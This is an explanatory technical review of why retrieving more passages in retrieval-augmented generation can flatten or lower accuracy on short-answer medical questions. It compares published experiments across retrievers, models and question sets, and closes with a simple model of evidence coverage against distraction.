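# Why retrieving more documents can degrade short answers in medical question answering

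## How retrieval-augmented generation answers short medical questions

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component looks through a document collection and places the best-ranked passages in the prompt, the text that a language model reads before it answers a question. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. RAG seems well suited to medicine because medical advice changes after a model's training ends and clinicians want to see sources. When the answer is a few words or a single label, scores often stop rising as the number of passages grows, even though more passages should provide more evidence and improve the answers. Scores sometimes fall, as Kim found in *MedBioLM* (2025) with free-text exam questions.

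### From question to answer

An exam question in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the process. A 57-year-old man has had two months of weakness in his right arm and leg. His forearm has wasted and its reflexes are weak, while his leg is stiff and shows a positive Babinski sign, an upward movement of the big toe that points to damage in the brain or spinal cord. Some relatives have had "musculoskeletal problems". Examinees must identify what is most likely associated with the cause of his condition. Reaching the answer, a mutation in the gene SOD1, takes two steps. The findings suggest amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and SOD1 mutations can cause the inherited form of ALS.

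*Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) reviews 70 studies and divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. During indexing, which happens before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into passages and stores them in searchable form. Jin and colleagues cut 18 medical textbooks into 231,581 paragraphs, and two doctors judged that these held enough evidence for 88 of 100 sampled US exam questions. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) uses a far larger collection, which combines 23.9 million articles from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, with textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. The index behind MedBioLM stores question-answer pairs instead of prose passages, so the model receives another question with its answer.

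The retriever, the component that ranks passages for a question, can work by keywords or by meaning. The standard keyword method is BM25, which adds up one contribution for every query term t that passage D contains. Kim (2025), in *MedBioRAG*, a related paper by the author of MedBioLM, gives it as:

BM25(D, Q) = sum, over the terms t in question Q, of IDF(t) × TF(t, D)

IDF(t) = log[ (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1 ]

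TF(t, D) = (k₁ + 1) × f / [ k₁ × (1 − b + b × length of D / average length) + f ]

Here N is the number of passages in the collection, n the number that contain the term, and f the number of times the term occurs in D. The constants k₁ and b control how much repetition and passage length matter. Rare words add much more to the score than common ones, and the gain from repeating a word shrinks quickly. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) searched a collection of 125,847 textbook passages with k₁ at 0.9 and b at 0.4. To use invented frequencies, if "Babinski" occurred in 100 of those passages and "weakness" in 5,000, then in a passage of average length a single "Babinski" would add 7.1 to the score, and three mentions of "weakness" would add 4.7.

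Keyword search depends on shared vocabulary. In an example from MedBioRAG, a search for "heart attack" can miss a passage that only uses "myocardial infarction". The exam question above has a worse version of this problem because it never mentions ALS or SOD1 and may share hardly any distinctive words with the passage that links them.

Embedding retrieval tries to get around this. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns the question and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers), and the retriever ranks passages by the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

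similarity(Q, D) = (v_Q · v_D) / (‖v_Q‖ × ‖v_D‖)

A value near 1 means that the vectors point in almost the same direction, as they should for texts with similar meanings. MedCPT, a biomedical retriever that works this way, was trained on PubMed search logs. But Kim and colleagues stress that a passage can closely resemble a question without helping to answer it. For example, a page about stroke is similar to a case of one-sided weakness but may not contain what is needed to answer a question about that case.

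Some systems merge the keyword and embedding rankings. Nourbakhsh and colleagues scored each passage by adding its values of 1/(60 + rank) from the two lists. A passage ranked third on both lists (0.0317) therefore scores higher than one ranked first on one list and tenth on the other (0.0307).

The system keeps the top k passages, where k is the retrieval depth. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used 5. Kim and colleagues used 16 where experts had to check every passage by hand, and 32 in their larger tests. The basic pipeline passes on k passages even if only one, or none, is useful. A program then pastes the passages and the question into a fixed template with an instruction, without marking which passages matter. The language model, called the generator, writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In MedBioLM, the instruction for free-text exam questions is to give "concise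 and accurate answers", and the output is cut off at 50 tokens. For multiple-choice questions, the instruction is to give one letter, and the limit is two tokens.

### Why short answers are unforgiving

BioASQ, an annual competition in biomedical question answering, allows short and long answers to be compared within one question set. Experts write two reference answers for most questions, according to *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023). The "exact" answer is yes or no, a name, or a list of names, and the "ideal" answer is a paragraph. Software compares submitted exact answers with the reference, allowing for synonyms the experts listed. Experts mark submitted paragraphs from 1 to 5 on whether they contain the necessary information, whether they include irrelevant information, how repetitive they are and how well they read. The organisers noticed that these graders seemed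 content with imperfect paragraphs as long as they contained the needed answer.

In the case of the man with the weak arm and leg, a reader can still learn a good deal from a paragraph that diagnoses ALS and explains the reflexes but names the wrong gene. The short answer "mutation in SMN1" gets no credit, even if the model had the diagnosis right. SMN1 is the gene behind a different disease, spinal muscular atrophy, and was one of the wrong options in the exam. A yes/no answer leaves even less room for partial correctness, because anything that flips a correct choice makes the whole answer wrong. Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE-1 do give partial credit to free text, but a reference answer of three or four words contains few words to match.

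### The question sets

MedQA, introduced by Jin and colleagues, has 12,723 English questions from US medical licensing exams and practice exams, with 10,178 for training and 1,273 for testing. Of 100 questions they sampled, 98 described a patient, as the ALS question does. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks one of four options. MedBioLM uses a free-text version without the options, so the model has to write "mutation in SOD1" or something close to it. Removing the options can also make the search harder, because the system can't include them in its queries. One of Jin and colleagues' systems searched for the question together with each option in turn, so one of its queries contained "SOD1".

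The questions in PubMedQA come from the titles of research articles. One example is "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" The paired abstract reports atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in 16% of patients on statins and 33% of the others, and the label is yes. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) provides 1,000 questions that experts labeled yes, no or maybe, and supplies each abstract without its conclusion as evidence. To test retrieval, researchers remove the whole abstract so that the system has to find the evidence. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) calls this version PubMedQA*, and *MedCite* (2025) uses the same setup.

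BioASQ questions reflect what biomedical experts want to know in their work. One yes/no question in *Overview of BioASQ 2024* (2025) is "Is levosimendan effective for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis?", and the answer is no. Other questions require a name as the answer, such as "Which virus is best known as the cause of infectious mononucleosis?" (the Epstein–Barr virus). The experts avoid questions that are controversial or have no clear answer in the literature.

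Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) built *HealthContradict*, a dataset of 920 items based on 81 yes/no health questions. Each item includes two documents that contradict each other. For "Can coffee help you lose weight?", one document recommends green coffee for weight loss and the other answers "Of Course Not!" The reference answer is yes, based on a meta-analysis of caffeine studies. The dataset's documents average 2,347 words, so a single "passage" can be longer than a whole set of retrieved textbook paragraphs.

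Accuracy figures from these sets are not directly comparable because their baselines differ. Random guessing gets 25% on four-option MedQA. Always answering "yes" gets 55.2% on the labelled PubMedQA questions, and always answering "no" gets 73.5% on HealthContradict.

### Measuring what the retriever found

A final score cannot show whether the retriever missed the evidence or the generator failed to use it. To look at retrieval separately, Kim and colleagues worked from lists of "must-have statements", the individual facts that an adequate answer requires. Medical students then checked every retrieved passage against every statement. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one of them, fully or in part. A passage that supports none is a distractor. Two of the resulting measures recur throughout the research on retrieval depth:

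Precision at k = relevant passages among the top k ÷ k

Coverage at k = needed facts that at least one of the top k passages supports ÷ all needed facts

Researchers calculate both for each question, then average across questions. For the ALS case, Jin and colleagues list three pieces of textbook evidence: ALS starts with uneven weakness, often in one limb; it causes overactive reflexes and stiffness; and its inherited form can involve SOD1. Suppose a retriever returns these five passages.

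| Rank | Passage | Needed fact | Precision to this rank | Coverage to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early signs of ALS | Uneven weakness | 1/1 = 100% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 2 | Stroke and one-sided weakness | None | 1/2 = 50% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 3 | Compressed nerves in the neck | None | 1/3 = 33% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 4 | Reflexes and stiffness in ALS | Overactive reflexes | 2/4 = 50% | 2/3 = 67% |
| 5 | Spinal muscular atrophy and SMN1 | None | 2/5 = 40% | 2/3 = 67% |

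Going from one passage to five doubles coverage, from one third to two thirds, but cuts precision from 100% to 40%. The missing third contains the answer. The fifth passage is also a hard distractor, meaning that it closely resembles a useful passage. It describes an inherited disease with weak limbs and names a gene, which is the kind of answer needed. Jin and colleagues observed a similar gap in coverage in their own system. When a question asked for a mechanism or a treatment, the search was likely to return evidence for the diagnosis but none for the step after it.

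Real retrieval can do worse than the invented list. In another example, a 67-year-old smoker with a mild cough needs an abdominal ultrasound. The top five passages concern a smoker who has lost weight, lung cancer, urinary infections, smoking and hardened arteries in women, and tobacco use disorder. Each passage matches something in the case, but none supports the ultrasound, so precision at 5 and coverage at 5 are both zero.

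### Knowledge in the model and knowledge in the prompt

Even with zero coverage, a model may answer correctly, because its original training may already have stored the fact in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning changes those weights through further training on example questions and answers. For each pair, the training procedure raises the probability of every token in the reference answer, given the question and the tokens before it. It does this by minimising −Σ log P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x), where x is the input and y the reference answer. For short answers, Kim fine-tuned GPT-4o on MedQA's 10,178 training questions in two passes. The input x can also include retrieved passages, as it does in MedBioRAG, so fine-tuning and retrieval can be combined. The main difference is that fine-tuning changes the model for every later question, while a passage in the prompt affects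 only one answer. Zhang and colleagues call what the weights hold parametric knowledge and what the prompt supplies contextual knowledge. The two can conflict, for instance when a model has learned that coffee aids weight loss and then receives a page that contradicts this.

### What to compare

A fair test of retrieval runs the same model, with matching instructions and settings, under three conditions. The model gets only the question in the no-retrieval baseline, the question and the top k passages in the retrieval condition, and the question and passages that people have confirmed contain the answer in the known-evidence condition. Suppose a model scores 60% alone, 62% with retrieved passages and 85% with known evidence. It can evidently use good evidence, and the search limits its score. If the known-evidence score were 63%, a better retriever could hardly help, and the problem would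 be how the model reads or how the test scores its answers.

Several of the question sets let researchers compare answers given with and without documents. BioASQ has one phase in which systems answer before they see any expert material and another in which they receive evidence that experts selected. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (2026) describes both phases for 280 new test questions. PubMedQA comes with its abstracts, which researchers can supply or withhold. Zhang and colleagues tested models on HealthContradict with no document, with the correct document alone, and in conditions that include the incorrect one.

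Known evidence is never a perfectly controlled condition, though. BioASQ's experts select sentences from abstracts, so their snippets may be shorter than retrieved passages as well as more relevant. There can also be many snippets, with an average of more than 11 per question in the 2022 edition of the set. With PubMedQA, retrieval can even have the advantage, because a search of PubMed may return the original abstract with its conclusion intact, which is easier to use than the version supplied with the question. The correct documents in HealthContradict are ordinary web pages, as *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) points out, so a page can support the right answer without being a good medical source.

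## How accuracy changes as more passages are retrieved

Researchers measure the effect of retrieval depth by asking the same model the same questions several times, changing only k, the number of passages retrieved. In published results, as k increases, accuracy may fall from the first passage on, rise and then fall, stay nearly flat, or keep rising. One study of medical questions found three of these patterns with a single model.

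### A steep fall on free-text exam questions

In the MedBioLM paper, Kim tested a model on the free-text version of MedQA with one to five retrieved items per question. The main measure, a word-overlap score called ROUGE-1 that runs from 0 to 100, fell from 11.33 with one item to 2.58 with five. The other measures also fell.

GPT-4o, the general model that Kim started from, scored 4.35 on this task without retrieval. If the curve shows GPT-4o's scores, retrieving one item more than doubled its score, and retrieving five lowered it to below 4.35.

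Kim does not clearly state which model the curve belongs to. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o with retrieval scores 6.86 and the fine-tuned model with retrieval scores 40.51, but the curve starts at 11.33. The curve is more likely to be GPT-4o's, since the fine-tuned model would have had to lose most of its score at k = 1 to start that low. The 6.86 also lies between the two ends of the curve, so it could come from a run with two, three or four items, but Kim doesn't give the value of k for the main comparison. At its best, retrieval added 7.0 points to GPT-4o's score if the 11.33 is used, but only 2.5 if the 6.86 is used.

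Kim attributes the decline to noise and conflicting information. This is plausible, but nobody labelled the retrieved items as relevant, irrelevant or contradictory, so the experiment can't separate the effects of noise, conflict and a longer prompt. It also lacks a run with known evidence.

The result is harder to generalise because the index consists of question-answer pairs. The keyword search covers both the questions and the answers, so an item can rank highly because its question resembles the new case or because its answer contains some of the same words. For the man with ALS, the closest match might be another ALS case that asks about treatment and whose answer is the drug riluzole. Five such items would put five short answers into the prompt, all in the form the model has to produce and most of them wrong for this patient. A textbook paragraph about ALS contains fewer ready-made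 wrong answers for the model to copy. Kim did not compare an index of question-answer pairs with one of textbook passages, so how much this contributed is unknown.

### The same abstracts, different models

In June 2026, Nourbakhsh and colleagues published a much larger comparison. They tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on ten sets of health questions. For each set they tried four retrievers: BM25, a simpler keyword method called TF-IDF, MedCPT, and the merged BM25 and MedCPT ranking. They also tried four collections. Two of these, 16.2 million PubMed abstracts and the textbook passages, were written for experts. The other two came from the public web and contained 1.2 million Yahoo Answers posts and 112,165 patient questions with doctors' replies from HealthCareMagic.

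Seven of the question sets call for open-ended answers of up to 300 tokens. The other three are multiple choice: MedQA, MedMCQA (from Indian medical entrance exams) and the medical part of MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. The main runs always retrieved five passages (k = 5). Across the seven open-ended sets, no collection raised any model's average ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words shared with the reference, by more than 1.18 points. PubMed abstracts helped much more on BioASQ's summary questions, raising Llama-3.1-70B's score from 21.93 to 28.98. On the multiple-choice sets, all three smaller models lost accuracy with every collection.

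For the depth experiment, the team used only BM25 and the PubMed abstracts, and retrieved k = 1, 3, 5, 10, 25 and 50 abstracts for a stratified subset of the questions. The open-ended scores barely changed as k increased. Between k = 5 and k = 50, ROUGE-L moved by less than 0.2 points for every model. BERTScore, which compares texts by their embeddings and so gives credit for similar meaning, stayed between 51.33 and 51.53 for Llama-3.1-8B across all values of k.

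On multiple-choice questions, results differed by model. The middle columns of the table below give accuracy in the main runs, averaged over the three question sets. The last column describes the depth experiment.

| Model | No retrieval | PubMed abstracts, k = 5 | Accuracy as k grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7% | 68.6% | Falls after k = 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 80.9% | Peaks at k = 5, then falls |
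| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 79.7% | Best at k of 25 or more |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4% | 86.9% | Best at k of 25 or more |

Mistral-7B ended at 51.22% with 25 or more abstracts, a very large loss on questions where guessing gets 25%. Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 72.83%. It had scored 79.34% on the full question sets with the same retriever, the same abstracts and k = 5, so the subset was evidently harder for it. The scores therefore aren't directly comparable with the main runs, and the direction of each curve is more informative than its height.

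All the models had the same questions and search results, so the models themselves, or how each one handles its prompt, must explain why accuracy rose for some and fell for others. Size alone does not explain it, because Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are about equally large, and one got worse as more passages were retrieved while the other got better.

Accuracy that rises as more passages are retrieved also doesn't prove that retrieval helps. Qwen2.5-7B did best with many abstracts, but in the main runs it scored 3.6 points lower with five abstracts than without retrieval. Part of its improvement may have been a recovery of accuracy lost with the first few abstracts. A study needs a no-retrieval baseline to determine whether retrieval itself hurts accuracy, which is a separate question from whether a larger k does.

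### Three shapes from one model

Nourbakhsh and colleagues were partly responding to a more optimistic study, *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a toolkit called MedRAG and tested how its accuracy changed with k, the number of snippets retrieved. Xiong, Jin and colleagues generated answers with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They searched 65.3 million text snippets with four retrievers, merged the rankings, and repeatedly doubled k from 1 to 64.

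Accuracy on three sets of exam questions (MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU) rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of snippets retrieved, up to 32, so going from 4 snippets to 8 helped about as much as going from 16 to 32. But with eight snippets or fewer, retrieval interfered with GPT-3.5's existing knowledge. Beyond 32, accuracy could drop again.

Accuracy followed a different pattern on the two question sets based on research articles. On PubMedQA without the supplied abstracts, accuracy was already high with a single snippet and declined as more were added. On BioASQ's yes/no questions, it jumped with the first snippet and continued to rise. The logarithmic growth therefore applies to three of the five question sets, and only up to k = 32.

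On MedQA, the growth in accuracy with more passages also left it only slightly above the score without retrieval. In their main comparison, Xiong and colleagues measured 65.04% without retrieval and 66.61% with the same merged retriever and collection, a gain about as large as the margin of error they report for each figure. Much of the growth apparently only recovered accuracy that was lost when few passages were retrieved. Retrieval helped far more on the two sets whose curves diverged, raising accuracy from 36.00% to 67.40% on PubMedQA and from 74.27% to 90.29% on BioASQ.

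The results on PubMedQA and BioASQ may diverge because of how much relevant text each question has. For 79.6% of the PubMedQA questions, the retriever ranked text from the source article first, and there was usually little left to find after that. BioASQ's experts tend to link many snippets to each question, so the second or tenth result can still contain evidence.

Xiong and colleagues and Kim's MedBioLM study both used MedQA, but accuracy rose with k in the first study and fell sharply in the second. Xiong and colleagues let the model choose among four options, while Kim made it write the answer. The studies also used different models, retrievers and collections. The questions alone therefore don't determine whether accuracy rises or falls as k increases.

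### Short answers that improve with depth

The evidence that short answers can benefit from many documents comes mainly from general-knowledge questions. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) put 1,500 questions to 11 models. The questions came in equal parts from Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches; HotpotQA, where the answer requires facts from several passages; and ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous and have more than one correct answer. The team split Wikipedia into 20 million chunks and searched them with BM25 and with an embedding retriever. They gave the models 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 chunks in ranked, reversed or shuffled order.

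The prompt's instruction was to answer "in a concise manner without any explanation", and its sample answer was "Hong Kong", so the answers were short in much the same sense as in MedBioLM. A second language model graded each answer by whether its meaning agreed with the reference, so correct answers weren't penalized for different wording.

Average scores can hide changes on individual questions, so Cao and colleagues also defined three measures for each question. Let f(q, k, o) be the score on question q with k documents in order o, and let f(q, 0) be the score without retrieval.

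No-degradation rate = share of all runs in which f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)

Retrieval size robustness = share of runs, leaving out the smallest k, in which f(q, k, o) is at least as high as at every smaller k

Retrieval order robustness = average of 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of f(q, k, o) across the orders

If a model answers a question correctly with 5, 25, 50 and 100 documents but incorrectly with 10 and 75, the question scores 3/5 on size robustness, because only the runs at 25, 50 and 100 are no worse than any run with fewer documents. The order measure is stricter than it looks. If the model is right in two of the three orders, σ is 0.47 and the score is only 0.06.

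All 11 models scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini exceeded 90%. For most models, average accuracy generally rose as documents were added. Cao and colleagues conclude that developers need not worry much about how many documents to retrieve and can keep adding them until the prompt is full, if they can afford it.

A model can be robust without being accurate. One that gets every question wrong under every condition would score 100% on all three measures, because its answers never get worse. Larger models tended to have lower no-degradation rates than smaller ones, since they answered more questions correctly without retrieval and so had more correct answers that retrieval could turn wrong.

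The question-level results also show a drawback to filling the prompt. A size robustness of 85% would mean that in 15% of runs the model did worse than it had with fewer documents. The average rises anyway, because more questions change from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but that is little help to a user whose medical question is among those that got worse. To measure the effect of these losses, Cao and colleagues calculated how accuracy would change if a model could always keep its best answer from the current or any smaller number of documents. For GPT-4o and Mistral Large, accuracy would have risen much faster as documents were added than it actually did.

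Two features of the setup favoured rising curves. The prompt instructed the model to ignore the retrieved text and answer from its own knowledge if the text didn't contain the answer. Also, the smallest k above zero was 5, the largest value in Kim's experiment, so the results could not show a sharp drop between one document and five.

### A peak at ten documents

An earlier experiment on one of the same question sets came out differently. Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, tested Mistral-7B on 948 ASQA questions with up to 100 Wikipedia passages. They scored an answer by the share of the reference short answers that appeared in it word for word. Five passages per question served as known evidence, so the team could also check how much of that evidence the retriever had found at each depth. These are the results with an embedding retriever:

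| Passages in the prompt | Known evidence found | Correctness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 27.3 | 25.3–29.2 |
| 1 | 9% | 30.7 | 28.8–32.7 |
| 5 | 28% | 37.6 | 35.4–39.6 |
| 10 | 39% | 38.7 | 36.6–41.0 |
| 20 | 49% | 38.1 | 36.0–40.4 |
| 100 | 69% | 32.8 | 30.6–34.9 |
| Known evidence only | 100% | 50.7 | 48.7–52.8 |

The confidence intervals make this one of the clearest cases of accuracy rising and then falling. The values at 5, 10 and 20 passages can't be told apart statistically, but the drop from 10 to 100 is too large to be chance. The model gave fewer correct answers at k = 100 than at k = 10 even though the retriever found more of the known passages (69% compared with 39%). A second retriever produced the same pattern at a slightly higher level, with 41.6 at k = 10 and 36.1 at k = 100.

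With 100 passages, accuracy was below its peak but still higher than with no passages. In MedBioLM, by contrast, the curve returns to the baseline.

Cao and colleagues also included ASQA, and most of their models kept improving on average across the three question sets. Part of the difference may be due to the models, which were mostly newer or larger than Mistral-7B. Model age does seem to matter, since the older Llama-2-7B did best on ASQA with only four or five passages in Leto and colleagues' experiments. The instructions also differed. For answers with citations, Leto and colleagues told the model to use only the search results, so it could not fall back on its own knowledge when the results were poor.

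### Specialist collections in 2026

Private or highly specialised collections are a harder test because a general model's training covers less of their contents. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generation-Augmented Generation*, tested Qwen3-8B on 1,294 questions about immunology adjuvants, substances that strengthen the response to a vaccine. For each question, a retriever picked 30 passages from a collection of 813 research papers, a second model reranked them, and Qwen3-8B received the top 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9.

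| k | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, adjuvants | 53.58 | 60.01 | 60.63 | 60.78 | 60.48 | 60.59 |
| BERTScore, catalytic materials | 57.50 | 60.22 | 61.14 | 60.38 | 60.31 | 60.70 |

Li and colleagues describe both curves as improving and then declining, with the best results at k = 5 for adjuvants and k = 3 for materials. The highest scores are at those values, but the decline after them is tiny. For adjuvants, the first passage added 6.4 points, and later passages changed the score by less than one point. The materials score rises again at k = 9. Without confidence intervals, there is little reason to think either curve has a real peak. Both seem to me roughly flat after the first passage, apart from a small rise up to k = 3 or 5.

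*DeepEra* is a closer match to the description.

*DeepEra* (2026) compared 3, 5, 10 and 15 reranked passages on scientific questions. Five passages gave the highest F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Beyond ten passages, F1 and precision dropped, although recall still rose slightly.

The most recent of these experiments uses a current model and a much larger unit of text. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) had Gemini models write management plans for 3,200 patient scenarios from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians with a long article, or monograph, on each condition. A model first saw the titles of 354 monographs and chose up to K of them to read.

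Here K is the maximum number of monographs the model can retrieve. Gemini 3.8 Flash retrieved 3.84 on average when allowed five, and 6.22 when allowed nine. Raising the maximum above three brought in more of the right monographs, but also competing ones that largely cancelled the benefit. There was still plenty of room to improve, since the model's plans followed the guidance in 83.1% of cases without any monograph and in 96.2% when it received only the relevant excerpt. The answers were long, so the result is weak evidence about single-label answers, but it suggests that strong models in late 2026 still gain little from retrieving more documents.

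Outside medicine, *AuthTrace* (2026) reports that answers became more accurate as the number of retrieved passages (k) rose from 5 to 10 to 15, even though precision, the share of those passages that supported the answer, fell. Its questions concern collections of writing by a single author, where many passages share the same themes and some answers have to be assembled from several documents. Across the systems tested, correctness correlated strongly with the share of the evidence found (0.96) and had no clear relationship with precision.

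### Which conditions go with which shape

| Shape | Cases | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Falling from k = 1 | Kim: free-text MedQA. Xiong and colleagues: PubMedQA | Short answers or labels; in PubMedQA, one article usually settles the question |
| Rising, then falling | Leto and colleagues: ASQA. *DeepEra*: scientific questions. Nourbakhsh and colleagues: multiple choice with Llama-3.1-8B | Later results still add evidence, but the generator copes badly with what comes along with it |
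| Flat | Nourbakhsh and colleagues: open-ended answers after k = 5. Li and colleagues: both collections after k = 1. Bergamaschi and colleagues: management plans after K = 3 | Longer answers; the first few passages bring most of the gain |
| Rising | Cao and colleagues: general knowledge. Xiong and colleagues: BioASQ. *AuthTrace*: single-author collections. Nourbakhsh and colleagues: multiple choice with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B | Evidence often spread over several documents, or a generator that tolerates long prompts |

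Which group a study falls into depends on the range of k it tested. The curve reported by Leto and colleagues would count as rising if they had stopped at 10 passages and as falling if they had started there. On the exam questions used by Xiong and colleagues, accuracy rises up to k = 32 and may drop at 64, so that result could go in either of two rows. Values of k are also hard to compare across studies because the retrieved units differ in length. Five monographs contain far more text than five textbook passages of 1,000 characters, so a model that does well with k = 50 in one study may be reading less text than a model that does poorly with k = 10 in another.

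Two studies come close to isolating what changes the shape of the accuracy curve, because each kept the retriever and collection the same. Xiong and colleagues also kept the model the same and found that the shape varied with the question set. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that it varied with the model when the questions stayed the same. Both the question and the model therefore affect whether accuracy rises or falls as more passages are retrieved, and a value of k that suits one combination may be wrong for another.

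Among a question's features, the number of passages it needs seems to be the best guide to how many to retrieve. PubMedQA questions need one article, and accuracy falls with more, while BioASQ and *AuthTrace* questions can use several. Ranking also matters, because a system that reliably puts the best passage first has less to gain from retrieving more. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) similarly found that, with medical textbooks as the collection, retrieving many candidates, reranking them and passing on only a few worked better than giving the model a large unfiltered context.

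The role of answer length is less certain. The flat curves mostly come from long answers and the steepest fall comes from short ones, which fits the idea that short answers are more fragile. But the models tested by Cao and colleagues also gave short answers, and most of them improved as more passages were retrieved, so a short answer is evidently not enough to make a curve fall. None of these experiments varied k while asking the same questions in both short and long formats, so they can't show how much of the fall in MedBioLM comes from answer length rather than the index, the model or the scoring.

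## Why later passages add little evidence and much noise

A retriever puts its highest-scoring passages first, so if the scores reflect relevance, each further passage is less likely to contain useful evidence than the one before. Even when a later passage does contain useful evidence, an earlier one may already have supplied the same fact. In Leto and colleagues' ASQA experiment, each of the first 10 passages added an average of 3.9% of the known evidence and each of the next 90 added only about 0.3%, but the generator had to process all of them.

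### Right topic, missing fact

Retrievers look for passages that resemble the question, but medical evidence often doesn't resemble it. Kim and colleagues point out that an answer may depend on the findings that distinguish one diagnosis from another. A doctor identifies these findings by reasoning about the case, so they need not appear in its description. Sometimes a retriever even returns passages on the wrong topic. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, it returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy.

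A different embedding model may not solve this. When Kim and colleagues later replaced MedCPT with a general-purpose model, the final results did not consistently improve.

Going further down such a ranking mostly adds text that resembles the question. *VistaTree* (2026) measured this with questions about long documents that combine text and images. Retrieving thirteen times as much text lowered precision from 15.2% to 3.5%, while F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose only from 38.1 to 40.4. These figures overstate precision, because a passage counted as relevant if it came from the same page as the evidence, whether or not it contained the answer.

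Retrieved passages can also repeat each other, even when there are only a few. Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026) found in *RAG-X* that 22% of the evidence retrieved by their best medical system was redundant, at only three passages per question.

### What experts found in the top 16 passages

Kim and colleagues first posted their study in November 2025 and have since revised it. They used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online consultation platform and 100 cases from MedBullets, a collection of practice questions for US medical licensing exams. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without the top 16 passages retrieved by MedCPT, for a total of 800 answers.

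The questions came with 1,924 must-have statements, almost ten per question. Clinicians had already marked those for the patient questions. For the exam cases, GPT-4o selected them from expert-written explanations, and its choices agreed with a medical student's on 80.9% of the 293 statements the student checked.

Eighteen medical experts then made 80,482 judgments. Nine medical students checked the retrieved passages (30,784 judgments) and traced the models' references back to passages (26,032). Nine residents and clinical fellows judged whether the statements in the answers were true (15,970) and whether the answers included the must-have facts (7,696). Agreement on the retrieval labels was fairly good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

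| Top 16 passages | Patient questions | Exam-style questions | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Must-have facts covered | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

On average, three or four of the 16 passages a model received were relevant. For exam-style questions, only two or three were relevant. As the number of retrieved passages rose from 1 to 16, precision fell and coverage improved only gradually.

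Similarity search should produce a gap between the two kinds of question, because patients usually name the drug or condition they are asking about, while exam cases describe symptoms and leave the diagnosis to the reader. Some of the gap could also come from the fact lists, since clinicians compiled one set and GPT-4o compiled the other.

These figures include partial support, so if anything they overstate coverage. Coverage of 27.8% doesn't mean that most of the exam questions are unanswerable, because the lists contain the facts for a complete explanation, and one or two of them may be enough to choose the right answer.

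### A simple model of coverage and noise

Li and colleagues explain their best results at three and five passages as a compromise. With too few passages, the system misses evidence, and with too many, distractors compete with the evidence in the prompt. *MRAG* (2026), a biomedical benchmark, likewise attributes losses at larger k to the irrelevant documents that come in. A small formula shows when one effect outweighs the other:

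A(k) = C(k) × a × (1 − d)^(k−1) + (1 − C(k)) × b

A(k) is the expected accuracy with k passages, and C(k) is the chance that at least one of them contains the answer. C(k) is a simpler measure than the share of must-have facts that Kim and colleagues measured. The generator's accuracy is a when it receives a single passage that contains the answer, and b when the answer is missing and it has to rely on its training. When the answer is present, each extra passage removes a fraction d of the generator's accuracy by distracting it or contradicting the evidence.

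The numbers below are invented for illustration, with a = 0.9, b = 0.3 and d = 0.04.

| k | Chance that the answer is present | Accuracy if present | Contribution if present | Contribution if absent | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

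Going from one passage to three helps because the retrieved text then contains the answer for 20 more questions in every hundred. Going from five to ten adds only five more, and the generator becomes less accurate on the 75 for which it already had the answer. The system's accuracy is lowest at k = 10, even though it retrieves the most answers there.

Subtracting A(k) from A(k+1) gives the exact condition for one more passage to help. Writing g(k) for a × (1 − d)^(k−1), the accuracy when the answer is present, the increase in C has to exceed:

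C(k) × d × g(k) / [g(k+1) − b]

At k = 1, that is 3.2 percentage points. The second and third passages add an average of 10 points each, so they are clearly worth including.

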